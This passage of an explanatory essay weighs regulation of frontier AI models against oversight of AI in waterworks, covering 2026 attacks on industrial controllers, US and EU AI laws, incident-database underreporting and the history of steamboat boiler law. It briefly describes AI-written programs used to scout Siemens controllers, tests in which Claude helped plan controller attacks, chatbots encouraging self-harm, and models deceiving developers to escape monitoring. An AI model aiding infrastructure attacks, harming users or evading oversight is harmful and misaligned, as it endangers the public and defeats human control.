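However, a developer cannot always fix a model remotely. A correction to K-water's offline language model would have no effect until somebody installed it. Companies that release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, have even less control. Bengio and colleagues consider misuse of these models harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. An update sent to every user can also spread a fault widely, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

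### No older regulator, and little time

A water regulator can sample the water, but a model that answers medical questions, writes computer code and advises on chemistry has no single product to test in the same way. A medical regulator might examine a diagnostic tool built on the model, and consumer and privacy laws apply to the company that sells it. But until recently no public body was responsible for checking whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. If hackers used the model to attack a waterworks, the water regulator would have no authority over the model's developer.

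The models also change quickly. Their abilities improved rapidly in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, according to the safety report's press release (PR Newswire, 2026). In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI could help with many steps of a cyberattack but could not reliably carry out a long one alone. Agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors (TechInformed, *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*). Those findings concern models available before February, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

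Frontier models change so quickly that a safety test for them, unlike a turbidity limit, may be obsolete within a year, so supporters of this view want institutions in place before the next models arrive. The pace of change also makes lasting rules hard to write, and a law that identifies dangerous models by their size may miss smaller ones that later become just as capable.

### Attacks on industrial controllers in 2026

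Hackers can use frontier models to attack a waterworks that has never bought any AI. This argument for scrutinizing the models first is the one most directly relevant to infrastructure, and events in 2026 offer some evidence for it.

In July 2026, attacks on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves, hit water systems in at least seven American states. Minnesota counted at least 30 municipal facilities among the targets and Michigan reported nine systems, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*. CISA saw hackers target more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that month, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*.

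The attacks did some physical damage. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the effects "included loss of pressure and flooding", according to Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattacks target water systems in multiple states* (2026). Utilities issued boil-water notices, and some ran their equipment by hand. State officials said the incidents had not compromised drinking-water quality, and *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also reported no evidence that the attacks had made the water unsafe.

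In Braham, Minnesota, staff noticed that the well supplying the town's water tower was malfunctioning. They isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Nobody lost water, because the tower usually holds enough for two days. In Plymouth, staff disconnected compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer pumping stations and switched to manual operation. Both towns still had people who could run the equipment without its computers, a skill that critics of infrastructure AI fear losing.

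The evidence that AI was involved comes from a separate warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published in August 2026. The agencies reported that hackers were using AI-written programs to scout Siemens controllers in the United States and prepare attacks on them. Water, energy, and food and agriculture were among the most targeted sectors. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such programs.

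They described the threat as active but the damage as possible. The effects they listed included injuries, broken equipment and failures that spread to other systems. They judged that the hackers were probably still gathering information and preparing, and did not link the AI-written programs to the flooding or pressure loss in July.

News reports made the connection seem firmer. Sabin (2026) wrote in the Axios article *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the programs targeted a device that had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. But the FBI and EPA had named Rockwell controllers in July, whereas the August warning was about Siemens. The two campaigns may still be related, since the security firm IOActive (2026) noted that by 22 July federal agencies had also observed an Iranian-affiliated group targeting Siemens and Schneider controllers.

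The OECD's public incident monitor includes an entry titled *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The entry's text is labeled as AI-generated. It classifies the Siemens activity as an incident in which AI had already led to significant harm, a classification that the agencies' warning does not support.

Sabin also cites a *Telegraph* report that Iranian-backed hackers had forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the country's wider electricity supply. Details such as the type of plant and which devices the hackers had reached were still unknown in August. An expert at the security firm Nozomi Networks had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

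### What AI added to the attacks

Experts told Sabin that AI reduced the time and expertise hackers needed but did not fundamentally change how they broke in. Previously, hackers might have had to buy a controller or study its technical manuals before attacking it, but now a model could explain much of what they needed to know.

In *AI in the Breach*, investigators at Dragos reached a similar conclusion about an intruder who used AI to target a water utility. The models gave the intruder no new abilities specific to industrial equipment, but they could help someone already inside the office network notice that equipment. Dragos had not seen AI agents disrupt infrastructure on their own. The company sells industrial security, so it had little commercial reason to play down the threat.

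Models may since have become more useful to attackers. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop strategies for attacking controllers that water utilities use. Although these were only tests, they support the developers' decision to treat cyberattacks as one of the main dangers.

The latest campaign shows how much skilled people can do with ordinary tools. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November by Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, analyses an Iran-linked group that targets water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. The group had prepared for 18 months and needed no custom malware, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). It has moved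 from defacing screens to sabotaging computers used for safety processes, as Geller (2026) reported in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*. AI could make such attacks possible for less patient groups, but this group was dangerous without much apparent help from AI.

All this supports scrutiny of frontier models, since a developer may be able to detect a customer planning an attack and close the account. It supports basic security at least as strongly. The agencies told utilities to disconnect controllers from the internet, install security updates and strengthen access controls. These measures work whether a person or a model wrote the attacker's program, even against attackers who use open-weight models that no developer can switch off.

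Supporters of the frontier-first view can argue that utilities are slow to act on security advice. In 2024, the EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 large water systems and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, which served about 26.6 million people. The EPA also reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements for risk assessments and emergency plans. Persuading a handful of AI developers to tighten their safeguards may be quicker than fixing the weaknesses at thousands of utilities, even if it stops fewer attacks.

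Small utilities will need help in any case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) brought together volunteers to support operators with little money or expertise for security. The organisers doubt that these operators will use AI-powered defences. Among other measures, they suggest a "Day Without Internet", a drill in which staff run the service offline. The drill would also prepare staff to work without a remotely hosted dosing model.

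### What the new laws require

Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have given frontier developers duties that have no close equivalent for developers of dosing software. All three laws use the amount of computation needed to train a model as a rough measure of its power. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act start at 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵.

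| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act: models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, using the same thresholds | Developers above 10²⁵ operations, or whose models the Commission designates |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The same | No fixed number |
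| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish information about each new frontier model when they release it, and send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. The law requires reports of *critical safety incidents*, which include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. New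 York's law is similar and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

In Europe, developers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice helps them show that they comply. It names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also sets deadlines for incident reports. The shortest is two days, which applies when a model's involvement has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

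The American laws would not cover some serious infrastructure disasters. If a language-model agent running a waterworks misjudged the coagulant dose and caused an outbreak as deadly as Milwaukee's, more than 50 people would die. But SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and a dosing mistake is not on the list.

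The attacks in 2026 might not have counted either, even if they had killed people. If hackers used a model to write a program and then directed the attack themselves, the model would not have acted without human oversight. The EU's duties could apply more easily, because they cover incidents to which a model contributes indirectly. But if nobody were hurt, the disruption would still have to be "irreversible", the same restriction that narrows the Act's reporting rule for high-risk systems.

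### What scrutiny at the source leaves out

Most of the AI described at Hwaseong would fall far below these thresholds. Training a few random forests on three years of sensor readings might take, at a generous guess, 10¹⁵ operations, which is one ten-billionth of the EU's threshold and one hundred-billionth of the American ones. A frontier developer could fix every known fault in its language models without affecting how coagulant is dosed.

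Supporters can answer that small models can do only limited harm and that sector regulators already test water quality. The models used in plants are also changing. K-water is working with OpenAI, and if more utilities build their software on frontier models, scrutiny of those models will cover more of a plant's operations. For now that scrutiny covers little, and a company could still choose a smaller open-weight model that falls below the thresholds.

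Even a waterworks that used a frontier model would learn little about the model's reliability from tests for dangerous abilities. Chin distinguishes harms that occur because a model succeeds at something people do not want from harms that occur because it fails at something they do want. Tests for weapons knowledge or hacking skill address the first kind, but a waterworks needs to know how often the model will fail, especially in a storm.

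A language model that set the dose every five minutes and chose correctly 99.9% of the time would make 288 decisions a day and about 105 mistakes a year. Most of those mistakes might be harmless, but testing whether the model could help design a weapon would not identify the harmful ones. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues found that general-purpose models can do well in complex settings yet fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. A very capable model may therefore be a poor choice for a control room.

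Developers test for accuracy and false information as well as dangerous abilities. But they cannot test a model on a particular plant's river, with its sensors and staff, so someone closer to the plant has to. Chin judges that risk management is less mature among the companies that build on frontier models than among the developers.

### Ranking risks without reliable odds

The argument from severity also depends on how likely the worst outcomes are. Suppose AI in infrastructure killed 20 people a year, and a catastrophe involving frontier models would kill 5 million. (Both numbers are invented.) The two risks would cause the same expected number of deaths if the yearly probability of catastrophe, p, satisfied:

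p × 5,000,000 = 20

This gives p = 0.000004, or 1 in 250,000. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is more likely than that would put frontier models first on this measure.

Published forecasts are generally far higher. Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, gave a median of about 2%. Even the lower forecast would put frontier models far ahead.

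Critics distrust the calculation because forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against, and skill at predicting elections or wars may not carry over. They also argue that once a possible disaster is large enough, even a tiny guessed probability outweighs every ordinary harm, so almost nothing an inspector found at a waterworks could change the ranking. Chin, who takes catastrophic risks seriously, complains that people mostly describe the danger of extinction vaguely, with few step-by-step accounts of how it would happen.

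The lack of past cases does not make the probability zero, though, and the estimate for infrastructure is no firmer. Nobody has counted the people harmed by AI in waterworks, and the correlated failures described in the Carnegie paper are also mostly hypothetical. Some measures make sense even if the chance of catastrophe is small. Publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents cost a company with more than $500 million in revenue relatively little. Halting the development of stronger models would cost far more and would need much better evidence about the odds.

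## Whether few recorded incidents mean few failures

Nobody knows how often AI fails in infrastructure. A critic may take the small number of recorded cases as proof that nobody is looking, while someone who trusts the sector regulators may take it as evidence of a good safety record. The recorded cases come mainly from three public incident databases, which draw mostly on the news and so can count only the failures that somebody noticed, blamed on AI and made public.

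### How the databases collect incidents

Sean McGregor modeled the AI Incident Database (AIID) on aviation safety databases so that developers could learn from one another's mistakes. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near miss involving AI. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID in mid-2026. McGregor is a co-author, so the paper's criticisms of the database come partly from its founder.

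About 84% of the AIID's 5,866 submissions came from 123 named people, most of whom send in articles they happen to read. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named contributors had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database by May 2024. The articles came most often from the *Guardian*, the *Verge* and the *New York Times*, which have little reason to cover coagulant dosing.

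The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also reviews submissions from the public. It accepts controversies, such as a company training an image generator on its competitors' pictures, as well as harms. But it defines an incident as something "sudden" that has become public.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated monitor. A news-tracking service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant stories. By mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some are duplicates, because the software processes articles in four-day windows and may treat a later follow-up as a new event. Mengesha's team searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had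 encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend.

None of these methods suits a fault that develops slowly. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that the AIID and AIAAIC both treat an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over time rarely appear in them. In the earlier example of a dosing model that drifts for two years, the only event to report would be the storm.

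### Which industries appear in the counts

CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the 2024 workshop report on AI in infrastructure, labelled nearly 300 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) between June 2022 and June 2024. Annotators recorded which industry was using the AI and could choose more than one. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 268 of these labels. Agarwal and Nene published a similar count for the 905 incidents in AIAAIC in May 2024. The table gives the seven most common industries in each count.

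| Labels in the AIID (268 in total) | Incidents in AIAAIC (905 in total) |
|---|---|
| Information and communication: 82 | Media, entertainment, sports and arts: 193 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation: 35 | Automotive: 86 |
| Transport and storage: 28 | Politics: 75 |
| Wholesale and retail: 20 | Technology: 60 |
| Law enforcement: 16 | Education: 58 |
| Education: 15 | Banking and financial services: 40 |
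| Health and social work: 15 | Business and professional services: 35 |

Media and arts made up 21.3% of the AIAAIC incidents. None of the 268 AIID labels was for water, energy or farming, but the charts list only the 18 categories that annotators used, so they don't show whether those three were available. Many of the categories match headings in the United Nations' standard classification of industries, which covers farming, energy supply and water supply separately, but CSET adopted only part of that classification. Without a heading for waterworks, annotators would probably have chosen "other", which has three labels, or public administration, which has 13, so the count can't be missing many such cases.

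The AI Incident Database's field guide, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, includes a separate question for annotators about which critical infrastructure sectors an incident affected. The answers would be more useful here than the industry labels, but the published charts omit them.

The 28 transport labels probably reveal little about freight. The charts do not separate cars from lorries or ships, so it is unclear exactly how many of the 28 involve self-driving cars. But Tesla was the most frequent deployer in the whole AIID in May 2024, with 39 incidents, and the robotaxi company Cruise had 12, so most of the 28 are likely to involve cars that drive themselves or assist the driver.

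AIAAIC's figures are even less informative about infrastructure. Agarwal and Nene list only the top seven industries, so water, energy and farming could each have had up to 35 incidents without appearing.

Both counts are more than two years old, and the AIID has more than doubled since May 2024. Newer breakdowns by industry are hard to find. CSET has stopped its work, and contributors fill in the optional labels inconsistently (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to label AIID reports, but its severity scale rates individual incidents, so it misses harms spread across many events.

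The AIID does contain at least one case about water. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025, mentions an AI system that failed to monitor declining water quality in rivers. That system was used for environmental monitoring, not drinking water treatment.

### Six stages between a failure and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six stages. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI and record it. Someone then has to disclose the record, the database has to capture that report, and the event has to fall within the database's scope. A failure that drops out at any stage leaves no entry.

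Suppose 1,000 chatbot failures and 1,000 dosing failures happen in the same year. The table uses invented pass rates to show how many of each would get through each stage.

| Stage | Chatbot pass rate | Chatbot failures left | Dosing pass rate | Dosing failures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 900 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Attribution | 0.95 | 855 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 770 | 0.6 | 60 |
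| Disclosure | 0.6 | 462 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Capture | 0.8 | 369 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 369 | 1 | 2 |

About 37% of the chatbot failures and 0.2% of the dosing failures reach the database. A reader who compared the 369 chatbot entries with the 2 dosing entries might conclude that chatbots fail about 200 times as often, although both kinds of failure were equally common. The gap is this large because moderate differences in pass rates at several stages multiply together.

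Disclosure and attribution account for most of the difference. Chatbot failures are six times as likely as dosing failures to pass the disclosure stage and almost five times as likely to pass the attribution stage. Even if better meters let the plants detect every dosing failure, the number of entries would rise only from about 2 to 4, because someone would still have to recognise that the software had chosen a bad dose and then tell people outside the plant.

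The 37% is much too high for chatbot failures that happen in private. Mengesha's team estimated that in 2025 American users had about 4 million conversations in which they sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. The team combined estimates of the number of users with OpenAI's figures on how often users seek such support and how its models respond, and assumed that other companies' chatbots were similar. The AIID had 12 matching entries for that year, some of which covered many conversations.

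So the databases also miss a huge number of chatbot failures. A failure gets recorded when somebody sees it and makes it public, which is much more likely to happen with a shocking answer that spreads on social media than with a private conversation or a wrong dose. The small number of waterworks entries is therefore weak evidence that infrastructure AI has a worse reporting problem than every other kind of AI.

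### What journalists and contributors select

Richards and colleagues point out that news coverage tends to leave out harms that nobody has yet investigated or clearly described. Contributors to the AIID then submit only a small fraction of what the media report, almost always in English. A Korean newspaper could cover a dosing error at Hwaseong without anyone adding it to the database.

The interests of a few people can also affect the counts. Seven AIID incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, an AI product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues caution that this cluster may reflect who submitted the reports, since many came from a small team of the database's editors. If one of those editors had followed water treatment instead, the industry counts might differ.

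Incident records sometimes include failures that the public can't see. Patients couldn't check the predictions of Epic's sepsis tool, but independent research exposed its errors, and the tool has an entry. Outside researchers could also expose errors in a utility's dosing model, but they would have to ask for the records and the utility would have to provide them.

The AIID has tried to get more information from the companies involved. Since 2023 its editors have labelled reports that contain a company's public response to an incident. Richards and colleagues found only five official responses that a developer or deployer had volunteered, and these gave few details of what the company had learned or would change.

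### What companies tell their investors

Company filings are another source of information. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether these filings had covered the kinds of harm that later occurred.

They merged entries from all three databases into 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. In 1,901 of these, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the AI risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of each. A filing counted as a match if it mentioned the same type of risk, even in general terms.

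| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after the incident | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before the incident | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Half of the incidents therefore involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed beforehand or in its next filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. But the share of incidents whose risk type was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

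Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet did not mention a matching risk in any filing before or after.

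A dosing error would count as a system failure, which puts it in the better-disclosed group. But a city-owned waterworks has no shareholders to warn and does not file these reports. Private operators may not disclose much either. Companies that only used an AI system had disclosed the relevant risk in advance in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that only supplied one. A single bad dose would also matter little to investors in a large utility group, however serious it was for the town.

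The study starts from incidents that were already public, so it can't show how many failures stayed hidden. But if companies seldom report failures already in the news, they have even less reason to volunteer ones that nobody outside the company knows about.

### Separating harm from use

Even a complete list of failures would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. The number of incidents can rise because people report more of them, because people use AI more, or because each use causes more harm. To separate the last two, Mengesha and colleagues divide harm by exposure:

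harm per unit of exposure = number of harmful events / amount of use

They apply this to self-driving vehicles on American roads, whose crashes companies have to report. From 2024 to 2025, the number of reported crashes involving injury or property damage rose from 537 to 1,021, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4.

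They then put each trend into one of four groups. A risk is *escalating* if exposure and harm per use are both rising, and *mitigating* if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling. It is *concentrating* if exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, and *receding* if both are falling. Self-driving crashes count as mitigating. The label describes the direction of the trend, not whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

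Mengesha's team also classified chatbot conversations about self-harm as mitigating, though with less certainty. The estimated number of harmful responses rose by a factor of 1.7 between 2024 and 2025, while the number of relevant conversations tripled. After allowing for errors in the estimates, the team gave "mitigating" a weight of 59% and "escalating" about 10%. It assigned the remaining 32% to "unclassifiable" because the data might not support any of the four labels.

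The team sometimes declines to classify a trend, because readers might otherwise mistake missing data for an absence of harm. For AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies, one source showed data breaches at those companies falling from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40%. Nobody had counted the attempted attacks, so the team could not tell whether each attempt was becoming more or less likely to succeed. The team also declines if the plausible range for a number spans more than a factor of 100.

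The same rule would apply to dosing models. The team's software for searching incident databases abstains when it finds fewer than three full matches in either period, so it would report insufficient evidence rather than a low failure rate. Exposure, meaning the number of decisions the models make, is much easier to estimate for dosing. If all 43 of K-water's plants let a model choose a new dose at least every five minutes, the models make more than 4.5 million decisions a year, but outsiders don't know how many of them are wrong.

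Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from rising incident counts for AI in general. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, attributes the surge to wider use of AI but also sees it as a sign that efforts to prevent harm may be falling short. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimate that incidents per unit of frontier AI use fell by more than 80% between 2023 and 2025, because each year incidents roughly doubled while use grew by about 350%.

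The second result depends on rough data. The incident figure combines AIID entries with lawsuits, banned accounts and reports of abusive content, which measure different things. Trout, the lead author, works for a company that insures AI, and insurers have an interest in showing that such risks are manageable. The paper also acknowledges that businesses have reasons to hide failures and that news coverage may decline as AI becomes routine. Either could make the rate appear to fall even if safety had not improved.

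### Severe failures are harder to hide

People who trust the existing safeguards can reply that disasters get recorded even if small failures may not. If a dosing model made thousands of people ill, doctors would notice the outbreak, laboratories would test the water and lawyers would demand the plant's records. Mengesha and colleagues themselves expect databases to include acute, dramatic harms in regulated industries, such as a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates. Journalists also now check whether AI was involved, as they did after the FAA's nationwide ground stop.

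The funnel supports this reply. Suppose that severe dosing failures pass the six stages at rates of 1, 0.5, 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 1. (These figures are invented too. The attribution rate is only 0.5 because investigators might blame a low dose without asking what had chosen it.) About 38% of severe failures would then reach the database, and 62% would not. If seven had happened independently, the chance of finding no entry at all would be:

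0.62⁷ ≈ 0.035, or 3.5%

At the pass rates given earlier, about 1,660 ordinary dosing failures would have to happen before the chance of finding no entry fell to 5%. An empty database is therefore fairly good evidence against a series of disasters but almost no evidence against hundreds of smaller errors.

This favours the view that infrastructure AI has not yet caused great harm. It is weaker evidence that the systems are safe, because few plants have used them for long. Suppose 43 plants had each run a dosing model for three years without a severe failure, and that any such failure would have become public. Even if each plant had a 2.3% chance of a severe failure every year, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them had one in that time. At 1,000 plants, the same rate would mean 23 severe failures a year. If the plants shared a design, the evidence would be weaker still, because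 their failures would be correlated.

Smaller failures matter mainly as warnings. If a plant's operators keep correcting a model's slightly low doses, the model may do much worse in the next big storm, and other plants with the same supplier would benefit from knowing. The databases are least likely to contain these cases.

### What mandatory reporting would reveal

The American rules for self-driving vehicles show how many more incidents can be recorded when companies have to report them. Companies reported 1,558 crashes for 2024 and 2025 combined, more than the 1,460 incidents the AIID has recorded for all kinds of AI over its whole history. Few of these crashes would have made national news. Some have more than one report, and most caused property damage but no injuries.

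The duty also does not depend on anyone deciding whether the AI was at fault. A company must report a sufficiently serious crash if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A water regulator could, for example, require a plant to file a report whenever cloudy water set off the alarm after the settling basin and a model had chosen the dose during the previous day.

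In the invented example, suppose 95% of recorded dosing failures led to a report and the database captured every report. If plants had to report only the failures they attributed to AI, the number of entries would rise from 2 to 57. If they had to report every recorded failure that occurred while a model was in use, it would rise to 285. The other 715 failures would still be missing, mostly because nobody had noticed or recorded them. A reporting duty can't fix that, but automatic logs of each dose and turbidity reading would help.

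Many of these reports would concern storms or dirty sensors, so plants that still set their doses by hand should report the same alarms for the regulator to compare. If plants with dosing models had fewer alarms per 1,000 days of operation in similar weather, that would be much better evidence of safety than an empty database. If they had more, engineers could look for the reason before anyone became ill.

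Existing and planned laws on AI incidents cover much less than this, and reports under the EU's rules go to authorities, not the public. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure for severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Anonymity should make staff more willing to report their own near misses, though a voluntary system cannot produce a reliable failure rate. Publishing the reports may also reduce harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

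A new reporting duty would probably make AI look more dangerous at first. If the number of known dosing failures went from 2 to 285 in a year, newspapers might report a surge even though the plants had not changed. To interpret the figures, the regulator would also need to know how many days each plant had used its model. Mengesha and colleagues had to piece together self-driving mileage from an industry association's reports and social media posts by Waymo, the largest operator. A waterworks could get its days of use from its control system.

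## Whether regulation of infrastructure waits for disasters

A duty to report dosing alarms would need a new law or a regulator's order. A common complaint is that governments write safety rules only after people have died. If that is true of AI in waterworks and food plants, the duty will come after an outbreak. The complaint makes two claims, that governments do not act before a disaster and that they do act after one, and either could be false even if the other is true.

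### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term *focusing event* in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed it so that researchers could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, sets out the narrower definition, in which a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Birkland includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much political effect an event will have.

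Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) reports that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field. But many disasters bring a burst of criticism and leave policy unchanged. DeLeo's team cite research in which a single event seldom made new policy possible, while repeated experience of the same problem did. School shootings, for example, dominate the agenda but do not often lead to new policy, partly because rival groups compete to define the cause. Even when a law passes, it may only send more money to existing programmes, so its passage does not prove that lawmakers learned anything.

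Some events do have large effects. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But in a 2019 conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland calls the original theory "rather mechanistic" and at best incomplete. In the revised version, an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it does not create a policy by itself, because somebody must have a remedy ready while people are still paying attention.

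Slow harms, such as diseases that spread gradually, tend to reach the agenda through indicators like rising case counts. A slow drift in a dosing model would produce neither a sudden event nor a useful indicator, because incident databases hardly record such failures.

### Passenger steamboats

A boiler can burst if the pressure rises too high, or if the water runs low and the fire weakens the exposed metal. The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat came in 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The next year, Philadelphia's city council set up a panel, which proposed that every boiler should pass a strength test and have two safety valves, one locked so the crew could not tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the proposal, and Congress made both measures compulsory 35 years later.

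Several disasters in between changed little. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people, and a bill in the House of Representatives failed. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about 60. The federal government then paid for research by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for craftsmen and engineers. The researchers watched water boil in a glass cylinder and blew up boilers in a quarry. They showed that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one, and that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, although many engineers had believed the opposite. In 1836 the institute recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties, but Congress again did nothing.

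The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House would not. On 25 April the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing at least 120 people, and the House then passed the bill. This fits Birkland's revised theory well, since the disaster ended a deadlock over an existing bill.

The 1838 act was weak. Inspectors had to examine boilers twice a year, but the law gave them no criteria, and their only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each inspection. Two years later the Senate Committee on Commerce reported that some inspectors had issued certificates without boarding the vessel, taking the master's word that everything was in order. The committee wanted inspectors to pump water into each boiler under pressure, which it considered the only practical test of strength. It also blamed many explosions on water flowing back over red-hot metal and turning suddenly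 to steam. The Franklin Institute had disproved a similar theory four years earlier and had printed only 500 separate copies of its report.

Congress passed a stronger act in August 1852. It required a yearly pressure test at one and a half times the working pressure, let inspectors license engineers and pilots, and paid the inspectors from public funds. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, says that seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in the preceding eight months. That number may be too high, because figures in Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, imply about 240 deaths from explosions in all of 1852 on the western rivers, where most explosions happened.

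Langlois and colleagues also examined whether the laws worked. They combined records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled, in person-miles (one person travelling one mile). The table totals their yearly figures for the eight years on either side of the second act.

| Western rivers | 1845–52 | 1853–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions | 103 | 47 |
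| Person-miles travelled | 12.0 billion | 20.8 billion |
| Explosions per billion person-miles | 8.6 | 2.3 |

Some of this improvement would have happened without the laws. The rate had already fallen from about 80 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825 to under 6 in 1851, as builders and engineers made many small improvements. To separate the laws' effect from this trend, the researchers estimated how the rate had changed with time, the age of the boats and crowding, then checked for an extra drop after each act. They found none after the 1838 act and a large one after the 1852 act. Projecting the earlier pattern forward gives about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred.

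The projection may overstate the second act's effect, because a trend from earlier years would not fully reflect changes made just before 1852. Boats had begun to adopt glass water gauges, stronger boiler heads and the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was stopped at a dock. Even so, Congress passed the first act within months of a famous disaster, but the second, which specified exactly what inspectors had to test, seems to be the one that saved lives.

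### Boilers in mills and cellars

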